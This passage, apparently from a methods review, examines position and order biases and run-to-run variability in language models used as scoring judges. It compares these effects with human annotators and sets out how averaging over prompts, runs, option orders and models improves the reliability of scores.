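The scores that changed moved by 1.0 to 1.3 points on average, so most moved by a single step, as we would expect from position bias.

Some of these changes are run-to-run variability, since the study compared single scores. The relabelled prompts give a rough upper limit on that variability. On the largest collection, switching to Roman numerals changed 16.5% of GPT-4o's scores, and reversing the options changed 23.6%. For Qwen3-8B, switching to letters changed 30.5% and reversal changed 46.2%. Even if all the changes from relabelling were run-to-run variability, reversal would have added about 7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for Qwen3-8B.

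Scores can change this much without the judge getting worse. On the collection where reversal changed 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's scores, its rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.509 to 0.522. Two of the collections have human scores, which gives ten combinations of judge and collection. Reversal raised the correlation in eight of them, by at most 0.03 (for Mistral-Small), while random order lowered it in seven.

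Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying a descending list and avoiding a shuffled one. The evidence for a descending list is weak because the gains are small, and on the other two collections, which use GPT-4.1's scores as the standard, reversal lowered the correlation in seven of ten cases. Those results are also inconclusive, since GPT-4.1 is itself a judge and may have its own order effects.

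### Ten orderings of five options

Xu and colleagues placed every score in every position in the list to separate a judge's bias toward certain scores from its bias toward certain positions. For a five-point rubric, they used ten lists, made up of the five rotations of the ascending order and the five of the descending order.

| Rotations of the ascending list | Rotations of the descending list |
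|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

Across the ten lists, each score appears twice in each position and always keeps its description. A judge that gives an answer a 4 regardless of the order will therefore choose each position in two of the ten lists. The same holds for every other score, so an unbiased judge chooses each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the items are.

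Six open-weight models then scored 2,816 items with each list, at temperature 0, writing feedback before the score. The items came from two collections of chatbot answers, from SummEval's summaries, and from HANNA, a collection of short stories with human ratings. To test for bias, Xu and colleagues counted how often a judge chose each place and compared the counts with an even split:

χ² = Σₚ (Oₚ − N/5)² / (N/5)

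Here Oₚ is the number of times the judge chose place p, and N is the total number of scores. A value above 9.49 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The table shows how often the judge chose the first and last places for the two collections with human ratings. The last column measures the strength of the bias, averaged over all four collections.

| Judge | HANNA, first | HANNA, last | SummEval, first | SummEval, last | Spread of place effects |
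|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.72 |

On all four collections, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, while Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last. All six judges saw the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model, not only on the layout. Gemma-3-12B was less consistent, and chose the first option more often than the last on one set of chatbot answers.

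Of the twelve results in the table, only GPT-OSS-120B's on HANNA is consistent with an even split. But with ten scores for each of 1,600 summary ratings, the test can detect very small departures. GPT-OSS-120B's result on SummEval is significant even though the model chose the end places only 20.3% and 21.1% of the time. Gemma-3-27B has a bias large enough to matter. It chose the last place 31.4% of the time, so at least 11% of its scores went to whichever option was there instead of being spread evenly.

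The last column comes from a statistical model that splits the appeal of each option into three parts: how well the score fits the item, the judge's general tendency to pick that score, and the effect of the option's place in the list. The spread is the standard deviation of the place effects, on a logit-like scale. For Gemma-3-27B it is 0.72, so moving an option to a place whose effect is one standard deviation higher roughly doubles its odds. The imaginary judge at the start of this section, which adds 0.3 at each step, has a spread of 0.42, so its bias is close in size to GPT-OSS-20B's.

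The bias was about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Increasing the reasoning effort had an uneven effect. On HANNA, GPT-OSS-20B's χ² fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

Xu and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced the spread of the position effects by only 1%. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%, and showing the judge its earlier score before it scored again reduced it by 6%. Writing the rubric as running text raised the spread by 21%, so the list format is not the cause. Adding worked reference points that show what a 1 and a 5 look like helped most, cutting the spread by a third. These reference points may make the judge rely less on the order, but the bias remained significant in 11 of 12 tests.

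### Bias with two, three, five and nine options

If position bias came from having too many options to weigh, a shorter scale would reduce it. Xu and colleagues repeated the balanced test with two, three and nine options. Because χ² grows with the number of scores, they compared the results using Cramér's V, which for n options is

V = √( χ² / (N(n − 1)) )

V is 0 when the judge chooses all places equally often and 1 when it always chooses the same place.

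| Options | Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.080 |
| 9 | 0.220 | 0.158 | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.036 |

For five of the six judges, the bias was lowest with three or five options, and for four of them it was highest with two. With two options, V is the difference between how often the judge chose each position, so Gemma-3-27B's V of 0.172 means it chose one position about 59% of the time and the other about 41%. Replacing a five-point rubric with a yes-or-no one to get more repeatable scores may therefore make the scores depend more on which option comes first. GPT-OSS-20B is the exception, with its strongest bias at five points.

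The increase in bias from five to nine options is smaller than it appears in the table, because the nine-option figures cover only HANNA and SummEval, where the bias tends to be stronger, while the other figures average all four collections. On HANNA and SummEval alone, Gemma-3-27B's V with five options works out at 0.147, so its bias grew by half with nine options rather than doubling. On these two collections, the bias still rose for five of the six judges.

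### Which answer comes out on top

Position bias matters most when someone uses the scores to choose among answers. Three of the collections contain four candidate answers or summaries for each prompt. Xu and colleagues ranked the four candidates by their average score over the ten balanced orderings, then by their average over ten runs of the ordinary ascending list. The top-ranked candidate differed on 15% to 41% of the prompts, depending on the judge and the collection.

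GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall bias towards any position, but it was no more consistent. Its winner changed on 21% to 38% of the prompts when the options were reordered. Xu and colleagues attribute this to variation on individual items, since a new order can raise some scores and lower others without favouring any position overall.

Ties may account for part of it too. At temperature 0, each candidate gets nearly the same whole number in all ten runs of one list, so two of the four candidates will often share the top score. Averaging over ten different lists can break the tie, for example with 4.3 for one and 4.1 for the other. This is a good reason to distrust the original choice, but it is milder than a reversal between two candidates that the judge had clearly separated.

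Averaging over ten balanced orderings also raised the correlation with human ratings significantly in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and collection, compared with ten runs of the ascending list. The largest gain was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval, and the ascending list was never significantly better. Xu and colleagues conclude that changing the order helps only judges with a strong bias, but their figures support this weakly at best. Gemma-3-12B has the second strongest bias but gained nothing on HANNA, and the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B gained a little on SummEval.

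Ten random orders did about as well as the ten balanced ones, with differences in correlation between −0.008 and 0.015. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Repeating the ascending list ten times gave only 8% of that improvement, because the repeats are nearly identical at temperature 0.

This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a shuffled list tends to lower accuracy. A single shuffled list may be a worse prompt than an ordered one, while an average over several lists is better than either because their errors partly cancel. The average can also fall between whole numbers, which helps to separate items. When Xu and colleagues raised the temperature and averaged the sampled scores from Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation with human ratings on HANNA rose from 0.22 to 0.31, although its position bias stayed the same.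 Some of the gain from mixing orders could also come from averaging alone, and a comparison with repeated runs at temperature 0 cannot rule this out.

### The order of the criteria

Many prompts ask for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, so the criteria also have an order. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in the same way, using 12 orders for the six in HANNA and 8 for the four in SummEval. They then compared each criterion's average score at each position in the list.

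A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average score differed by 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale between a criterion's best and worst positions, depending on the judge and the collection. The largest single gap was 0.80 points. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's scores for how engaging a story is were 0.52 points above their average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

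A judge that handles the order of the levels well can still be sensitive to the order of the criteria. GPT-OSS-120B barely favoured any place in a list of levels, but it had average gaps of 0.25 and 0.30 points here. The cause may also be different, because the prompt told the judges to write one score per line in the order listed, without explanations, so a judge has already written three scores when it reaches the fourth criterion. A low score for coherence could pull down the score for engagement that follows it. If so, scoring each criterion in a separate request should remove the effect, but the experiment did not test this.

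Averaging over the orders significantly raised the correlation with human ratings in 6 of 12 cases, by up to 0.09. Random orders again did about as well as balanced ones.

### Reversed labels and human annotators

People are also sensitive to how a question lists its answers, so such an effect in a model does not by itself show that the model judges worse than a person would. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same changes of wording to five open-weight models and to paid annotators. In the main task, both groups chose one of five labels for a text, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The models answered 100 times per text and prompt, at a temperature of 0.6, so the study compares score distributions rather than single draws. Ten people annotated each text under each prompt, and each person saw only one version of the task.

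The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original prompt for the texts that both models and people rated. The last column shows the result of a separate test of whether the human answers changed.

| Change to the prompt | Models, average | Models, range | People | Significant for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "or" before the last label becomes "and" | 0.06 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | No |
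| Labels in capital letters | 0.25 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.27 | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | Yes |
| New labels, such as "mild" and "extreme" | 0.33 | 0.19–0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Numbers from 1 to 7 | 0.47 | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | Yes |

The divergence between versions was higher for people than for the models, but each human figure compares two sets of only ten answers from different people, and sets that small diverge a lot by chance. Replacing "or" with "and" can hardly change anyone's opinion of a text, so the human figure of 0.31 for that change is a fair estimate of the noise. Reversing the labels gave a human figure only 0.01 higher, while the models' average rose from 0.06 to 0.27. New labels and the seven-point scale changed both groups' answers, although the figures for the seven-point scale may be inflated because seven numbers do not line up with five labels.

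Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that reversing the labels affects people less than models. Their comparison supports this, but reversal still had a statistically significant effect on human ratings of offensiveness, and the human figures are so noisy that a modest shift would be hard to see. When the task was to name the emotion in a text, shuffling the labels had no significant effect on people. For the models, shuffling produced a divergence of 0.12 to 0.25, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for replacing "or" with "and".

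The effect on models also varied with the task. When the models rated politeness, reversing the five labels produced a divergence of 0.17 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.60 for Mixtral-8x7B. The average divergence for all the changes that the researchers had expected to be harmless was 0.10 for Llama and 0.15 for Mixtral. These figures do not show whether a model moved towards the first label or the last, because divergence has no direction.

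### Questionnaires with inverted scales

Most tests of reassigned numbers come from studies in which language models answer psychological or opinion questionnaires. The models describe themselves or state a view rather than score a text.

Khan and colleagues kept the numbers in order and reversed the labels. For a question about the importance of religion, 1 meant "very important" in one prompt and "not at all important" in the other. As with the switch from numbers to written-out options, every model's answers changed significantly, and the average shift was often larger than the spread between countries. Because "very important" changed both its position and its number, the result could come from position bias, a bias toward certain numbers or difficulty matching numbers to labels.

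The direction of the change can narrow this down. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025) gave three models the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four answers each, numbered from 0 (no symptom) to 3 (most severe). A second version listed the most severe answer first and numbered it 0. After conversion to the same scale, GPT-4o mini and a Llama model scored significantly lower on the second version, enough to change their severity category. The Llama model had counted as moderately depressed with the normal order. A Qwen model, which had scored in the normal range, scored slightly higher on the second version.

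The drop in the Llama model's score fits a pull towards later or higher-numbered answers better than a failure to follow the new numbering. Those answers are the severe ones in the normal version and the healthy ones in the inverted version. If the model had ignored the new numbering, its moderate score should have risen towards the middle of the scale. Qwen's small rise could come from a pull towards earlier or lower-numbered answers, or from an occasional failure to follow the numbering.

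In an older experiment, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024, *LMLPA*) reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions in the same order. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate itself on 44 personality statements at temperature 0, first on a scale from 5 ("very much like me") to 1 ("not like me at all"), then on one from 1 ("very much like me") to 5 ("not like me at all"). After conversion to the same scale, 16 of the 44 answers differed, and weighted kappa was only 0.401. A preference for the first or last description cannot explain the change, because the order of the descriptions stayed the same. Apart from any variation between runs, the change must come from the numbers themselves.

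The same study includes a test closer to ordinary scoring. GPT-4 Turbo rated 44 written answers for the personality they expressed, on a scale from 5 to 1, and then again with the meanings of the numbers swapped. Only 6 of the 44 ratings changed, and kappa was 0.877. The format seems to affect the score less when the model has a text to judge. These texts were probably easy to rate, though, because the prompt used to produce them called for a word such as "always" or "rarely" in each answer.

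Zheng and colleagues also tested the order of the five frequency words that the model could choose from in that earlier prompt. Listing them from "never" to "always" instead of from "always" to "never" changed the word in 8 of 44 answers. One of the eight changed only in wording. The model first wrote that it never generated disrespectful text, and then that it always tried to be respectful. Someone comparing only the frequency words would have counted this as the largest possible disagreement.

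*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents every scale both from high to low and from low to high and averages the two results. This largely cancels a steady pull towards one end of the list, but it does not remove a preference for or against the middle, because on a five-point scale the 3 is in third place in both versions. In the test by Xu and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B showed a preference against the middle places, choosing the first or last place for 46% of its scores on both HANNA and SummEval, compared with 40% for an unbiased judge. Correcting for this requires lists in which the middle score also changes place.

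## Averaging over runs, prompts and criteria

Averaging over several option lists helps because each list biases the scores in a different direction. Researchers can also average over runs, wordings, models and criteria, but averaging only reduces errors that differ from score to score. Ten runs of one prompt share that prompt's bias, so their mean has the same bias.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and runs

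Suppose a researcher has many wordings of a scoring prompt and would have accepted any of them. For one item, let σₚ be the standard deviation of the mean scores under different wordings, and σᵣ the standard deviation between runs of one wording. The average over p prompts with r runs of each then has the variance

σₚ² / p + σᵣ² / (p × r)

Repeated runs shrink only the second term, while new prompts shrink both. The table shows this for σₚ = 0.30 and σᵣ = 0.45. For ten runs of one prompt, the variance is 0.09 + 0.2025 / 10 = 0.110, so the standard error is √0.110 ≈ 0.33.

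| Prompts | Runs of each | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.17 |

With ten calls, the second term is 0.020 however the researcher divides them between wordings and runs, so a new wording always helps more than another run of an old one. Repeating a prompt is still useful because it saves the work of writing another wording and checking that it elicits the same judgement, and because the researcher cannot estimate σᵣ without repeats.

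These errors are distances from the average over all acceptable prompts, which may itself be wrong. If every wording lists the scale from 1 to 5 and the judge tends to pick later options, the average over wordings will still be too high.

Averaging over a whole dataset mostly cancels a prompt's effects on particular items, but not its general leniency. If leniency accounts for 0.05 of the 0.09 above, one run of one prompt on 1,000 items gives an average with a standard error of 0.22. The standard error is still 0.22 with 10,000 items, but using five prompts reduces it to 0.10. When two chatbots are scored with the same prompts, the general leniency cancels out of the difference between their average scores.

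This explains why, in the peer-review study by Hatzel and colleagues, the judges' average error had a standard deviation of about 0.02 between runs but up to about 0.25 between prompts. It also means that ordinary confidence intervals can mislead more as a dataset grows. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Intervals that did not account for the choice of judge and prompt contained the true value less often as the number of items rose, because they narrowed around a shifted estimate.

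More items help when the dataset is a sample from a larger set. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a mathematical study, shows that extra items reduce the variance that comes from differences between items, while extra repeats reduce only the noise of the calls.

### When more prompts or more models are worth the cost

Kishore extended the formula to several models and applied it to the simulated ratings of language learners' texts. The coefficients below measure how reliably each design ranks the texts. Differences between prompts and models count as error.

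| Prompts | Models | Runs | Calls per text | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four calls spread over two prompts and two models do better than five runs of one prompt, and making the twelve-call design five times as large adds only 0.01. The ranking of these designs depends on the variances Kishore chose, which are larger between models than between prompts.

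Messing found a similar pattern in real data. Three judges decided whether 141 chatbot answers were safe, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average result. Disagreements between judges about particular answers added 16.7%. Run-to-run noise contributed less than 0.5%, as did the wording of the prompt, not counting its interactions with other factors. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

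These small shares for run noise apply to the average over all the answers, where most of the noise cancels out. Messing notes that run noise is large for single answers. A dependable verdict on each item may therefore still require repeated runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often a few runs gave the same verdict as the majority of 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took about three runs, and 95% took eleven. On easy questions, one run was enough for 90% and three for 95%, so using the same number of runs for every item means making many calls that don't change the verdict.

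### The mean of the score distribution

When a judge outputs only a number, the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores can replace many repeated runs. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives the value that the average of sampled scores would approach as the number of runs grows. Wang and colleagues found that choosing between answers by this mean was more accurate than using the most probable output in 92 of 120 comparisons across four models and several ways of asking.

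The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer separately.

| Judge | Explanation first | 9 levels, most probable | 9 levels, mean | 99 levels, most probable | 99 levels, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% | 72.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 73.4% | 75.9% |

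The mean does best in every row at both scale lengths. When the model gives no explanation with its score, the mean also makes the longer scale unnecessary, since going to 99 levels lowers GPT-4o's accuracy and leaves Llama's unchanged. The extra levels helped the rounded mean, as described earlier, because rounding to nine levels discards distinctions that the unrounded mean keeps.

The mean also depends less on the number of levels than the most probable score does. Wang and colleagues measured how much the preferred answers changed between nine and 99 levels, where 0 is no change and 1 is a complete reversal. Without explanations, the figure for GPT-4o was 0.150 with the most probable score and 0.080 with the mean. For Llama, the figures were 0.201 and 0.042. A small change in the probabilities can move the most probable score from 85 to 90, while the mean moves only slightly.

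When a model writes an explanation before the score, the score probabilities describe only the scores that could follow that explanation. In the first section's example of the tax cut, reading these probabilities therefore removes only 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25. Only averaging over new explanations can reduce the remaining 0.16.

Even when a model gives only an answer, the probabilities it assigns can differ between requests. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, sent GPT-4o the same choice between two business models 100 times. The probability it gave the first one ranged from 0.68 to 0.92.

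Many hosted models do not expose token probabilities, and others expose only some of them. OpenAI's interface gave Wang and colleagues the 20 most probable tokens. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench on a 99-level scale without an explanation, these tokens covered on average only 88% of its probability. Decimal scores are also a problem, because a score such as 2.75 takes several tokens and the interface may not report every alternative at each step. Where the probabilities are missing, evaluators can instead sample repeatedly at a temperature above zero and average the scores.

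### Averaging over equivalent prompts

Thelwall compared the average of ten runs of a single prompt with the average of ten runs spread over a set of prompts. Each set contained three or four prompts that differed only in a verb, such as "score", "rate" or "grade". The test used the 2,780 journal articles and the Gemma3 model from the experiment on decimals.

The mixed average correlated better with the expert's scores than the typical single prompt did in all 15 sets, leaving out one set with many missing scores. The gain in correlation ranged from 0.009 to 0.050 and averaged about 0.03. In 11 sets, it also did better than the best single prompt. That matters because nobody can identify the best prompt without human scores, and a prompt that works well for one model may fail for another. Across 58 prompts, those that worked best for Gemma3 tended to work worst for GPT-4.1 mini.

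The two sets whose prompts produced fractions gained only 0.010 and 0.013, but two of the whole-number sets gained just as little, at 0.009 and 0.013. Prompts that produce fractions already separate the articles on each run, so mixing wordings may add less, but the evidence for this explanation is weak.

For five other models, Thelwall ran each of the 58 prompts once. The table compares how well scores from single prompts and the average score across all 58 correlate with the expert's scores.

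| Model | Average single prompt | Best single prompt | All 58 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.400 | 0.448 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, using token probabilities | 0.486 | 0.517 | 0.523 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.186 | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.224 | 0.257 | 0.417 |
| Magistral | 0.081 | 0.206 | 0.286 |

These gains are much larger, but they compare 58 calls with one, and 58 runs of a single prompt would also have reduced noise. The two rows for GPT-4.1 mini suggest how much of the gain is possible with a single prompt. Reading that prompt's token probabilities raised the correlation from 0.400 to 0.486, about 70% of the gain from averaging all 58 prompts. For that model, most of the benefit of averaging probably came from recovering information that a single whole-number score discards, and less from cancelling the effects of wording.

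Averaging improves the ranking of articles but does not necessarily correct their scores. In an example from Thelwall, an article that deserves a 4 averages 3.2 over five runs, and one that deserves a 1 averages 2.6. The order is right, but the first score is 0.8 too low and the second is 1.6 too high.

### Averaging over criteria

Another approach is to split the judgement into separate criteria. The online essay *Making LLM Graders Consistent* recommends using a fixed set of one or two dozen criteria, having the model score each from 1 to 10, ideally in separate requests, and averaging the results. It argues that the choice of criteria affects accuracy but hardly affects consistency, so even somewhat arbitrary criteria are enough to make scores consistent.

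Whether this works depends on whether the errors are independent. If each of k criteria has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of c, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

If the error on each of twelve criteria has a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.29. If the correlation c between the errors on any two criteria is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.60, and adding more criteria cannot bring it below 0.55. Errors are likely to be correlated if the judge scores all the criteria after writing one explanation, since a misreading of the text then affects every score. Scoring each criterion in a separate request makes the random part of the errors independent, but a judge that prefers long answers will still favour them on every criterion.

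Zhu provides an example of shared errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer, but rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present. Its totals on ten-entry checklists were therefore 0.46 too high on average, and adding more entries of the same kind would not bring the share of accepted points closer to the true share. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five lines would reduce the errors more than averaging would.

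The essay compares twelve calls with one, so some of the improvement comes from making more calls. Suppose an overall score varies between items with a standard deviation of 2 and between runs with a standard deviation of 1. Its reliability is 0.80 for one run and 0.98 for the average of twelve. Suppose instead that twelve separate criteria each have the same two standard deviations, and that an item's true scores on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the criteria removes some real differences between items, so the reliability is 0.96 if their errors are independent and 0.86 if the correlation between errors, c, is 0.3. On these assumptions, splitting the judgement into criteria is less reliable than repeating the overall question. Splitting is still worth doing if the criteria define the quality better or if each one is easier to judge, which is how the narrow yes-or-no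 checks in an earlier section achieved high agreement.

Scores can also change when each criterion has its own prompt. Camuffo and colleagues had four OpenAI models score one venture description on ten criteria from 0 to 100, either in ten separate prompts or in one joint prompt, with 30 runs of each. The mean scores differed significantly in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and criterion. Most differences were below 10 points, but one reached 15. The experiment used only one text, so it cannot show which method is more accurate, but a study should use the same method throughout.

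### Grouping after averaging

A researcher who needs only three categories can ask the LLM for one of three labels, or ask for a score on a finer scale, average it over runs and sort the average into a category. The rounding model from earlier allows a comparison of the two methods if the finer scale has enough points that its own rounding doesn't matter.

| Method | Category differs when the whole procedure is repeated |
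|---|---|
| Three labels, one run | 11% |
| Fine score, one run, then grouped | 11% |
| Three labels, majority of five runs | 6% |
| Fine score, mean of five runs, then grouped | 5% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the five runs. The fine score helps in a different way, by keeping the differences within a category. Items at 0.45 and 0.55 will get the middle label on almost every run, so averaging the labels cannot separate them, while averaging the fine scores can. Fine scores also let the researcher move the category boundaries later without running the judge again.

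The weakness of grouping scores is that the boundaries may not match how the judge uses the labels. Camuffo and colleagues asked three LLMs whether one business model was better than another, using yes or no, a five-point scale, and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini answered "no" almost every time in the yes-or-no format but leaned towards "yes" in the other two. When the researchers converted the longer scales to yes or no at thresholds fixed in advance, agreement with the direct answers was low. The test used only one pair of texts, with 20 runs per format, but it shows that grouped scores and direct labels can differ even when both are repeatable. It is better to base the boundaries on human labels for a small sample than to divide the scale equally.

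### A procedure for a new scoring task

A pilot should come first, on perhaps 100 items that cover the full dataset's range of quality. For tasks that score several criteria, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five prompt wordings, 10 to 15 runs of each and two models, with a minimum of three wordings, five runs and one model. Kishore advises six to ten wordings, because a variance estimated from three or four is very imprecise. If σₚ is the main unknown, six wordings with three runs each are a better use of 18 calls per item than three wordings with six runs each.

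Kishore suggests having two experts confirm, before the pilot begins, that the wordings are equivalent. Kishore would also let the output format and the order of the score descriptions vary, while Messing keeps the answer format and the level of reasoning fixed. Messing's rule is safer for the first stage, because format and order can then be tested separately. The level of reasoning can affect scores a great deal. When Camuffo and colleagues raised it for GPT-5, the mean score in a comparison of two ventures rose from 55 to 65 out of 100.

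The pilot data provide estimates of both variances in the formula. The average variance between runs of the same item and prompt estimates σᵣ². The variance between an item's six prompt means, averaged over items, estimates σₚ² + σᵣ² / 3. If these two figures are 0.2025 and 0.1575, σₚ² is 0.1575 − 0.2025 / 3 = 0.09, as in the worked example. A target error of 0.20 then requires either five prompts with two runs each or eight prompts with one run each.

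The next step is to run the same items on a second scale and with the list of levels reversed, keeping the wordings and number of runs the same. The researcher should then compare the normalised scores with a baseline from two batches of the original prompt. If reversing the list shifts the scores by more than the baseline, the final design should mix orders. Three to five orders usually give most of the benefit. A shift between scales is harder to remove, since a more detailed rubric barely changed it in tests by Jo and colleagues. The researcher can instead choose the scale that agrees better with human scores, or report the main result on both.

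The pilot needs some human labels to make that choice. In *Introducing HALC*, Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025) propose testing prompts systematically against a small set of expert codings instead of relying on undocumented trial and error. The final check should use labels that were not used to choose the prompt. Camuffo and colleagues suggest having experts label 5 to 10% of the texts when the scores will be used in a statistical analysis, because even small errors can bias the results if they are related to the variables under study. The labels can also reveal biases that averaging does not remove, such as the preference for longer texts in Kishore's simulation.

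Camuffo and colleagues combine the final scores by averaging first over runs, then over prompts, then over models. Within each prompt, they suggest using a median or a trimmed mean, which protects against parsing errors, but the median of a few whole-number scores brings back ties that a mean would break. They also suggest standardising the scores from each prompt before averaging. This removes differences in leniency, but it also removes the absolute level of the scores, so it works for rankings but not for pass marks.

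A published study should give the full prompts, the exact model version and dates, the temperature and reasoning settings, the number of runs and the share of outputs that the parser could not read. It should report the variance components with their intervals, the flip rate, the normalised spread and the shifts between scales and orders. It should also report the spread of the items alongside any reliability coefficient. That spread also matters when applying the rule in Camuffo and colleagues' protocol that a kappa below 0.4 should trigger human review or a new design.

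Scoring that continues for months also needs a fixed audit set. Camuffo and colleagues recommend rerunning it whenever the model or its settings change. If the audit scores shift by more than the run-to-run noise measured in the pilot, the old and new scores should be pooled only after a correction.
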